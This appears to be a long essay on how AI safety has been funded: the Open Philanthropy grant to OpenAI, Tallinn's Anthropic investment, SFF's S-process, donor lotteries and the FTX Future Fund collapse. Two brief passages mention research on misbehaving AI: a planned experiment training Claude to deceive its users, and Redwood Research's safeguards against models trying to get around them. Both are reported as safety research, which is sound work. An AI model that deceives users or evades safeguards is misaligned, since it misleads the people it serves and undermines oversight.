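Some people worried at the time that such investments would do harm. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund had put $15 million into Vicarious, another startup pursuing AGI. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an online post, describes a hypothetical in which this leads to $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that paid for basic research on making AI more capable, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work, with no strong incentive for safety. It is plausible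 that one investment would lead to others, since investors do look at where other investors put their money, and a stake could then bring much more money into AGI than the stake itself.

### A board seat at OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges, but it received far less. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's gifts at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts them at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. OpenAI later argued in court that Musk had promised $1 billion himself and never delivered it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

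As a co-founder, director and major donor, Musk had about as much influence over OpenAI as a donor can hope for, but only for a little over two years. He left the board in February 2018 after proposing to merge OpenAI into his car company Tesla so that it could compete with Google, which Altman and the other partners rejected, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026).

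Tallinn also offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met Dario Amodei and others there regularly, but he gave nothing. The largest gift from a funder whose stated reason was safety came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, with no restriction on its use. The $30 million total was sixty times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

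When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership (Open Philanthropy 2017). It expected most of the benefit to come from Karnofsky's involvement and said that the case for the grant depended on this. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any company or industry laboratory that was openly working towards transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit best. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on risk. A partnership would also let Open Philanthropy react to events it could not predict.

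When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI's public statements had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers' views in judging which organisations led the field. These ties probably gave it better information about OpenAI than any outsider had, but they also made the grant harder to treat as an independent endorsement.

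### What OpenAI received besides money

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy got the seat mainly in exchange for its public support. Some people had called the $30 million it gave a bargain because this was only 3 percent of the billion dollars OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman reasoned that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. A year later, someone deciding where to donate or work might see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that working there reduced the risk.

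A commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Another pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged, so $30 million might be a large share of its available cash. Hoffman answered that this would make matters worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organisation that Hoffman thought increased the risk. The grant either made OpenAI noticeably bigger or gained Open Philanthropy influence mostly through its endorsement of OpenAI.

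Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, has since defended it. He thinks that without it, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and turned to investors before 2019, or its first backers would have given more. He hopes the grant slowed AI development slightly and doubts that it had the opposite effect.

One critic replied to him by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million, and one ball in a hundred is a winner, meaning a model impressive enough to change the laboratory's prospects. A laboratory with $100 million then has a 63 percent chance of at least one winner, and another $30 million raises this to 73 percent. If the laboratory has access to $1 billion, it is almost certain to win anyway, and the grant makes almost no difference. Whether the 2017 grant sped up OpenAI therefore depends heavily on whether the 2015 pledges could be relied on.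 Moskovitz rejected the comparison. He had been a director of Vicarious, which was a pure research laboratory for most of its life, and had watched it raise several rounds of funding on an appealing story and modest milestones.

There is little public evidence about what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but adds that it is hard to know what any director changed. One forum user recalled a supporter of the grant saying that it had led to improvements she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements, a second-hand account that outsiders can't check. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities. That was the right question for this grant, but there is still no documented public answer.

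In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had complete formal control, but could not use it against employees and investors who were able to take the company's value elsewhere. A single seat bought with $30 million would have been unlikely to achieve more than the whole board did.

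### From donations to shares

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by its nonprofit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors' returns were capped. The operating agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and had no duty to try, and it advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". These terms had some appeal for someone who cared about safety, because profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit and investors could not overrule its board.

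OpenAI changed these terms as it became successful. It at first planned to buy out the nonprofit's control, which critics called a bait-and-switch on the donors and the public. In the restructuring completed in October 2025, the for-profit instead became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint those directors and received about a quarter of the shares. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Donors got no shares for their donations, although the foundation they had funded now had a fortune to give away.

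Musk had already sued over this change of direction. His complaint of November 2024 made 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims just before trial, and only two claims went to a jury in Oakland, California, as Fortune (2026) reported. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had used charitable gifts for something other than their purpose, and the other was unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

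The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and no juror accepted Musk's argument that it should run only from when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing. A donor who gives to a charity because of its mission may lose the right to sue by waiting to see whether a commercial subsidiary ends up serving the charity.

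The Oakland case was still unresolved in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once, but the court had not granted one, and he had not yet filed an appeal. Antitrust and related claims remained, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and his AI company xAI. The judge had doubts about the antitrust claims because competition in AI is fierce. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate all the unresolved claims (MLex, 2026). A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI, over the use of ChatGPT on Apple's phones, is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). That suit has no bearing on what a charity owes its donors.

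### Anthropic's first round

Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard about the plan and led the first investment round, a $124 million Series A in which Moskovitz also invested. Announcing the round, Anthropic promised research on making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and on building human feedback more closely into their development. It also said it wanted to build more capable systems, so the investors knew their money would fund that work as well as the safety research.

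Tallinn was glad that Anthropic took safety seriously, but he told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make every developer move faster. Instead of taking a board seat, he wanted it to go to someone who shared his worries. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser got the seat. About a year later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares.

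A 2023 Vox profile describes the safeguards Anthropic had planned. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which gave it some legal protection if shareholders sued it for failing to maximise profit. A new body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would hold a special class of shares that pay no dividend and cannot be sold. As the company reached certain dates and fundraising totals, the trust would gain the right to elect three of the five directors. Its trustees would own no other shares and would choose their own successors, and Anthropic's executives would have no veto. The seat that the Series A shareholders filled with Muehlhauser would eventually pass to the trust.

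The design is meant to fix the problem DeepMind's investors faced, since nobody can buy out a trust that is not allowed to sell. It also made the early investors' own influence temporary. The trust could still fail as OpenAI's board did, because its power also consists of choosing directors, and directors need a staff that will follow them.

By July 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, including about $400 million from Google. The Series A made up less than a tenth of the total. Tallinn had by then concluded that his plan had failed. An institute he had co-founded had published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other developers he had funded signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the developers and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude,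 while it dealt with safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems, and he now wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a model.

### Would other investors have paid anyway?

An investor choosing between a stake in a developer and a gift to independent safety research can compare the two with a short calculation. Let *I* be the sum, *V* the value of the influence that comes with the stake, and *h* the harm done by each extra dollar of AI development. Write *s* for the share of the money that other investors would not have supplied. The stake does

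*V* − *h* × *s* × *I*

of good. If independent research produces *r* dollars of benefit per dollar, and no other donor would have paid for it, the gift does *r* × *I*. The stake is better when *V* is greater than (*r* + *h* × *s*) × *I*. This ignores any profit on the stake, which the investor could give away later, and any gift of this kind to a nonprofit developer works the same way.

Nobody knows *h* or *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra dollar of development does $2 of harm and a dollar of independent research does $1.50 of good. A company wants to raise $100 million, and a safety-minded investor can put in $20 million.

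| | Oversubscribed round | Undersubscribed round |
|---|---|---|
| Offers from other investors | $300 million | $70 million |
| Share of the $20 million that others would not have supplied | 5% | 100% |
| Extra money for development | $1 million | $20 million |
| Harm from faster development | $2 million | $40 million |
| Influence must be worth this much to do any net good | $2 million | $40 million |
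| Influence must be worth this much to beat independent research | $32 million | $70 million |

In the oversubscribed round, the investor mostly takes the place of someone else, so even slight influence makes the stake better than doing nothing. The stake needs much more influence to be better than funding independent research, where the $20 million could have bought $30 million of benefit. The investor also needs more influence to justify a stake in the undersubscribed round, but influence tends to be easier to get there because the company needs the money and may accept conditions in return.

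The table probably understates the harm from investing in the oversubscribed round. Tallinn wanted to displace investors who don't care about safety, but those investors still have their money. If they put half of it into rival developers, the $20 million adds $10.5 million to AI development instead of $1 million, and the harm rises to $21 million. Influence over one company then has to make up for faster progress at others. If a well-known investor's stake also attracts further money, as the critic of the Vicarious round feared, *s* can exceed 1.

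*V* should also be reduced to account for Hoffman's point about endorsement. Tallinn has acknowledged this drawback, saying that signalling approval of Anthropic gave him pause and that he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time. An investor may also find it harder to criticise the company publicly afterwards, though Tallinn did so in 2023 while holding shares.

Tallinn says that Anthropic's founders could have raised the same amount elsewhere in their first round, perhaps at a better valuation, but did not want profit-seeking investors to shape their early strategy. He thinks it plausible that "aligned" investors helped with recruiting. His critic in that exchange accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. Tallinn has an obvious interest in believing that the founders could have raised the money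 elsewhere, and Google invested only after ChatGPT had made investors much keener. Still, the founders had held senior posts at OpenAI, and a very low *s* seems more likely than a high one for this round.

The founders who gave Muehlhauser a board seat could have raised money anywhere. That helps defend the funding against the charge that it sped up AI, but it also makes it harder to credit the money with his influence. The founders wanted people like him on the board and might well have listened to him anyway. By Moskovitz's account, Altman would likewise have been happy to have Open Philanthropy on board when OpenAI made its offer in 2017, but would not have minded a refusal. A seat won on such terms matters mainly if the founders later change their minds, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that it may not achieve much then.

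### When faster is safer

So far *h* has been positive, meaning that more money for a developer does harm. Anthropic's founders argued the opposite. One of them, Jared Kaplan, told Vox that lack of access to frontier models, the most capable in existence, severely holds back safety research. His colleague Evan Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and then see whether standard training methods could remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer. Ordinary training may already remove crude deception, in which case researchers have a tool whose value they don't yet know. Theory alone cannot settle the question, and few organisations outside the big developers can afford to build the models needed to test it.

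If Kaplan is right and the developer spends enough of its money on such work, an extra dollar may do more good than harm. If *h* is minus 50 cents, the ranking of the two rounds flips. For the investment to beat independent research, its influence now has to be worth $20 million in the undersubscribed round and $29.5 million in the oversubscribed one. An investor who trusts the company should therefore prefer a round that would otherwise have failed. Defenders of these investments sometimes say both that Anthropic is good for safety and that it would have raised the money anyway. Both may be true, but if Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, the investors lose most of the credit they would otherwise get for funding it.

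Vox called the argument for raising billions in the name of safety more than a little self-serving, and the incentive to make it is plain. The argument also proves less than backers need. Safety researchers may need access to frontier models, but that does not mean another company must build them. The case for a new developer is stronger if existing developers refuse outsiders access, or if rivals adopt the newcomer's practices. But rivals might also respond to a new competitor by releasing their own models sooner. The safety work that Kaplan described would then have to outweigh the risk from several developers moving faster, and nobody has measured either the benefit or the risk.

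Critics also object that the calculation misses the investors' combined effect when each investor does it alone. Suppose five safety-minded investors supply an entire round, and the other four would cover the gap if any one dropped out. Each finds that *s* is zero and concludes that their money does no harm. But if all five refuse, the company has to raise the whole round elsewhere. Tallinn's critic made a similar point about Anthropic and thought that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help start another AGI company. They might have withheld recruits and goodwill as well as money, which would have hurt more because ordinary investors cannot easily supply recruits and goodwill. Tallinn replied that a world in which he declined to invest does not look obviously better to him. In most such worlds, he thinks, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, and people who worry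 about AI have no shares and no say in the company.

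## Professional grantmakers, pooled funds and the FTX collapse, since 2014

Tallinn and Moskovitz also paid for safety research outside the companies they invested in, and left many of those funding decisions to others. Donors who cannot tell good research from bad usually delegate. A grantmaker (a person or organisation that decides where donated money goes) reads the papers, questions the staff and asks around, and the donor acts on the result. If a proper investigation takes $5,000 worth of a specialist's time, it costs as much as a $5,000 gift but only 0.5% of a $1 million gift.

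The donor still has to judge the grantmaker. It helps that a grantmaker makes dozens of decisions a year and often publishes its reasons. But nobody yet knows which grants made a disaster less likely, so this record is better evidence of taste and diligence than of results.

### Open Philanthropy's bets

Open Philanthropy, which took that name in 2014, chose causes by asking how much was at stake, how little other funders were spending and how much additional money could achieve. Within each cause, specialist staff mostly sought out recipients instead of waiting for applications. They investigated a possible grant, made the case for it to senior colleagues and recommended it to Good Ventures, which usually funded it.

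In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky called the approach hits-based giving. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, and he thought philanthropists could reason the same way. He argued that insisting on strong evidence or broad agreement would rule out many of the best opportunities. This is consistent with GiveWell's 2011 discount for speculative estimates if a few opportunities are far better than the rest, roughly as Ord had argued. Hits-based giving also makes grantmakers harder to judge, because even a funder who chooses well may see nine grants in ten achieve nothing.

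Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes what the organisation considers successes from ten years of this work. The organisation paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that evaluators now give to new models before release. It also supported Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, and Redwood Research, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute has since taken up Redwood's line of research. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These examples show that others found the work useful, but Coefficient Giving picked them itself, and some MATS alumni would presumably have entered the field anyway.

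Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding, and certain conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

### Small grants and personal budgets

Carefully investigating a small grant can cost more than the grant is worth. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant up to the end of 2024 was about $257,000, while the Long-Term Future Fund's was about $25,000. That fund opened in 2017 and pools donations from the public. It supports students, independent researchers and new projects that a large foundation would rarely notice.

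One of the fund's managers looks into an application, and then several of them score it between −5 and +5. The fund makes the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which depends on how much money is available. Averaging makes it hard for a single enthusiastic manager to get a project funded. With a threshold of 2.5, for example, an application with scores of 5, 1 and 0 fails because its average is 2.

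In regranting, a funder gives a regrantor a personal budget and lets them award grants on their own judgment, often within days. A good regrantor already knows the people concerned and can offer money to someone who would never have thought to apply. Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, runs such a programme in public and moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025.

A regrantor's budget can also depend on whether later evaluators agree with their grants. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka describes a version in which a regrantor might give a project $10,000 without waiting for the next funding round. If that round then awards the project money, the $10,000 returns to the regrantor's budget and can be granted again. Habryka also encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of regrantors whose grants later look highly effective. Both rules give regrantors a reason to fund whatever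 the next evaluators will like, which may differ from what would reduce the risk most.

### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, mostly to distribute Tallinn's money. It uses a procedure called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A round starts with the choice of recommenders, usually six, who read the applications. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and may not fund an organisation where they have one.

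Each recommender then draws a curve for each organisation, showing how the value of one more dollar falls as the organisation's funding grows. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns, and on each turn it allocates a little of one recommender's budget to the organisation where that person values the next dollar most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the simulated result, vote on which disagreements to discuss next, and revise their curves until these are locked at a final meeting. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one controls, and can adjust the final amounts.

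Suppose a funder gives two recommenders, Rosa and Sam, $300,000 each. They are considering a research laboratory, a policy group and a training school. The numbers below are their estimates of how much good each additional $100,000 would do.

| Recipient | Rosa: first, second, third, fourth $100,000 | Sam: first, second, third, fourth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
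| Policy group | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| School | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3, 0 |

Rosa goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 10. Sam then gives $100,000 to the school, valued at 9. Rosa values the laboratory's next $100,000 at only 8, but it is still her best option, so she funds it again. Sam values the policy group's first $100,000 at 7 and the school's second at 6, so Sam funds the policy group. On their last turns, Rosa returns to the laboratory and Sam to the school. The real software allocates money in much smaller steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021.

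| Who controls the $600,000 | Laboratory | Policy group | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Sam, $300,000 each | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Rosa $500,000, Sam $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One simulated recommender with the average of their estimates | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

With equal budgets, the school gets $200,000 although Rosa considers it worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this result and says that the system favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone likes. Averaging the two recommenders' estimates would move $100,000 from the school to the policy group, which both consider fairly good.

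SFF's 2025 round had a main track of six recommenders, two smaller tracks of three recommenders each, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom, and a simulated recommender that used everyone's average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, with $1,561,000 from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the average. For FAR AI, a research nonprofit, $676,000 of the recommended $919,000 came from the average. The funder's curves also affect the results. SFF had expected the freedom track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but it recommended almost $14 million.

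The procedure does not remove the temptation to free-ride. Suppose Rosa secretly values the policy group's first $100,000 at 9 instead of 5. If she enters her true estimate, she pays for it, Sam later pays for the second instalment, and each organisation ends up with $200,000, which is worth 30 by her own estimates. If she enters 5 and lets Sam pay, she can put all her money into the laboratory, which gives a result worth 33 to her. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a four-time SFF recommender, concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they cannot do so without it being obvious. Rosa would have to defend her 5 to colleagues who had read the same application.

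Applicants also have an incentive to overstate how much money they could use. In 2021 the software assumed by default that the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the largest amount an organisation could use. If the first dollar is worth 10 and the round stops funding anything worth less than 4, an organisation that can use $200,000 gets $120,000. If it persuades the recommenders that it could use $400,000, it gets $240,000. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but only if they notice the problem.

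### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

SFF's elaborate procedure depends on the quality of its recommenders' estimates. A first-time recommender in the 2026 round described the process in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which leaves about 20 seconds per application. The recommender believes they read no application in full, and says that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. The software also lost some of the recommender's edits. A colleague's curves implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of the curves after the first-time recommender objected.

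The organisers replied under *SFF is very suboptimal* that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and skim the rest, that people did divide up the work, and that the lost edits could be restored. They added that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year. Shorter application forms would be easier for recommenders to read, but the organisers expected them to attract more careless applications too.

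Donors delegate because they lack the time to investigate, but recommenders have complained that they are short of time too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that he could not seriously investigate all the promising applications in 2024 or 2025 and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2026, he thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load, even though he knew many of the applicants from earlier rounds and worked well beyond the nominal 30 hours. If the twelve recommenders of 2025 had each worked 30 hours and divided the $34.33 million evenly, they would have allocated about $95,000 per hour of work.

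Neither critic thinks the money was wasted. *SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and Mowshowitz remains positive overall. These are opinions, since nobody has measured the grants' results. The criticism of the workload is more credible because both critics had taken part in the process and had reason to be kinder to it.

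### The S-process opened to other funders

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 to offer the S-process to any approved funder, with a round every three months. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around 22 October. Tallinn and Moskovitz joined as the largest named funders, and the Long-Term Future Fund was to contribute about $2 million. Recommenders, whom Habryka calls evaluators, can assess only the applications on subjects they know. They still need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started, and 20 to 30 hours in each later round.

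Funders who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one wants the project to receive up to $100,000 in total, another wants it to receive up to $150,000, and their budgets are equal, they split the first $100,000 evenly and the second pays the remaining $50,000. The first therefore pays $50,000 and the second $100,000. If the first funder's budget is three times as large, each pays $75,000. Donors can see who else would pay, and how much, before they commit any money. This reduces the guesswork about crowding out, at least among donors on the platform.

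Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money donated on their advice, and the platform charges another 3 percent, so a $100,000 grant normally costs the donor $105,000. The evaluators' fee pays them for work that SFF's recommenders found exhausting. It also gives them a reason to attract funders and to recommend spending now rather than waiting, though they can read and criticise each other's advice. Habryka estimates that a funder with no trusted evaluator needs about 10 hours to choose one, compared with 50 to pick the grants directly.

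### Lotteries for small donors

Ten hours is a lot of work for someone with $5,000 to give. A donor lottery avoids this without a permanent grantmaker. For example, twenty donors each put in $5,000, and a random draw picks one to decide where the whole $100,000 goes. Each donor has a 1 in 20 chance of directing $100,000, so on average each still directs $5,000. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano organised an early one in the winter of 2016–17 for donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with money and time.

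The gain comes from doing the research once. Suppose that choosing well takes $4,000 worth of work and makes each dollar do 50% more good. For a $5,000 gift, the work adds $2,500 of good, which is less than the work is worth. For $100,000, it adds $50,000. Subtracting the winner's $4,000 of work leaves an average gain of $2,300 for each of the 20 participants. If all 20 did the research separately, they would do $80,000 worth of work to get the same $50,000.

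Participants in the lottery do not need to trust each other's judgment. A donor with unusual views should expect the others to spend their share on things that donor dislikes, but they would have done that without it. The winner can also give the money to a fund if the research suggests that its managers choose better.

A lottery wastes knowledge that donors already have. Mowshowitz advises people to give where they know something that others don't, such as a talented acquaintance whose project would look odd on an application form. The obvious opportunities have probably found a funder already, and a stranger who sees an unfunded project can't tell whether other donors overlooked it or rejected it. Someone who knows why a good project lacks money should probably fund it directly. The lottery suits donors who have no such knowledge and would otherwise pick a familiar name.

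### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund. They announced that it would give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments. The fund gave budgets to more than 100 regrantors, who made most of the 262 awards.

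Its database recorded roughly $32 million in awards for AI safety up to August, though recipients may have received less. The awards included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for theoretical work under Lionel Levine at Cornell University. Several recipients of regrants got funding only because a regrantor offered it. Some people dismissed the regrants as displacing other money, since established funders would have approved many of the same projects, but these recipients would never have applied to an established funder.

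FTX ran short of money in November, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Grantees still waiting for promised money lost funding they had planned to use. Those the fund had already paid could have to return the money, even if they had acted honestly and spent it on salaries. American bankruptcy law allows an insolvent company's administrators to reclaim some payments from the 90 days before it filed. They can also pursue gifts from the previous two years, and sometimes from further back under state law, if the company was already insolvent when it made them, because it received nothing of equal value in return. In December 2022 FTX's new managers asked recipients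 to return donations and warned that passing the money to another charity would not protect them.

Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism organisations, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. FTX's lawyers also went to court to get records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. Careful grantees that faced no claim still had to hold back money in case one came, so some grants could do little good for a long time after they arrived.

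Other funders could not immediately fill the gap. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its long-term causes while it reconsidered how good a project had to be to get funded, and the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar. The field came to depend mainly on money from Moskovitz and Tuna and from Tallinn. The Future Fund had spread its decisions among more than 100 regrantors, but all of their budgets came from one company, so they all lost their funding when it collapsed.

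### Few funders or many

Relying on a few fortunes causes problems even when none of them collapses. Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures supply a large share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that it was slow to act on its view that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable. It is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund founded in 2023, was already paying for some of that work. It also reports that many of its main grantees don't want any single funder to supply most of their budget. A policy group's influence can depend on who funds it, so right-of-centre groups benefit from having right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European ones.

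Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It has not published the calculation, and it has an interest in making the claim because it is looking for donors to advise. The claim is still plausible, because the projects that Good Ventures avoids for its own reasons should include some very good ones.

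The main argument for having few funders is the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. An AI safety project can do harm, for instance by publishing a dangerous method or antagonising officials whose help others need. A programme officer at Open Philanthropy said in 2023 that a substantial fraction of the rejected AI safety applications she saw looked harmful on balance.

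By the same arithmetic, a good project is also more likely to be funded when there are more funders. Suppose each funder judges independently, with a 5 percent chance of mistakenly approving a harmful project and a 40 percent chance of approving a good one.

| Number of funders | Chance that a harmful project finds money | Chance that a good project finds money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |
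| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% |

Going from one funder to five adds 52 percentage points to the good project's chances and 18 to the harmful one's. This is an improvement unless the potential damage from all the harmful projects reaches about three times the potential benefit from all the good ones. Going from five to twenty adds only 8 points for the good project and 42 for the harmful one, so it does more harm than good once the potential damage reaches about a fifth of the potential benefit. On these assumptions, a field gains a lot from its second and third funders, but adding a twentieth may do more harm than good.

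Real funders are less independent than this. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and that fund now gives through Lightcone Commons alongside Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other donors. If funders share information and assumptions, they will make many of the same mistakes, so a good project may have little more chance of funding with five funders than with two. If one funder mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the others are likely to do the same.

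The field could keep some of the benefit of having many funders if they told each other why they rejected projects. *Open Thread 441* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes grantmaking.ai, a public database where people can share evaluations of AI safety projects and donors can coordinate. But honest warnings are hard to get. Grantmakers usually stop investigating once a project is clearly below their bar for funding, well before they are sure it would do harm. Many of the most serious doubts are about an applicant's character, and few people want to put those in writing where the applicant might see them. A 2023 proposal was for a trusted intermediary to keep a confidential list of rejections and put funders who ask about a project in touch with those who rejected it.

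Neither S-process platform gives anybody a veto. SFF marks a recommendation with an asterisk for each recommender who publicly disowns it. SFF reported no asterisks in its 2023 round, but in 2025 its recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio carried two. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to criticise each other's plans and still share costs where their preferences overlap. The procedure reproduces the unilateralist's curse inside a single fund, since Sam can finance the school no matter how dangerous Rosa thinks it is. Only the funder can prevent this, by reading her objection and cutting Sam's budget or the grant itself.

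Some critics distrust the argument because it tends to recommend leaving decisions to whoever makes them now. A central gatekeeper can catch the mistakes it recognises, but nobody else can stop the ones it makes. In the 2023 discussion, one critic cited Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI as a reason not to centralise judgments about harm there. That grant had gone through a careful process at the field's leading funder, and people who worry about AI still disagree about whether it made things worse.

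### Whose research agenda

Researchers who depend on grants have reason to choose topics that grantmakers already favor. In SFF's 2021 round, applicants did better when their work fitted a familiar cause and a familiar account of how it would help. Mowshowitz thinks that constantly having to justify work to funders distorts the work, and he compares this to the damage he sees in academic science. He proposes giving unconditional money to people who have already done good work and letting them choose what to do next.

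The funders mostly concede that their views affect which research gets funded. Coefficient Giving asks other donors to correct for its blind spots and make bets it would not make. Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI's research but gave it a grant in 2016, partly to support a wider range of approaches. Tallinn appoints recommenders who disagree with one another. Habryka notes that this has led to grants for longevity research and legal rights for rivers, although a larger share has gone to work on advanced AI.

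The complaint would be unfair if it demanded neutrality, because donors hire grantmakers to judge which research is worth funding. It has more force when a researcher who disagrees with the main funder has nowhere else to apply, which is a reason to want several funders who think differently. Unconditional grants protect the independence of people whose judgment a donor already trusts, but they do little for newcomers, who have no past work to show and must still persuade a funder to pay a year's salary for an unfamiliar idea.

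## Matching, assurance contracts, quadratic funding and payment for results

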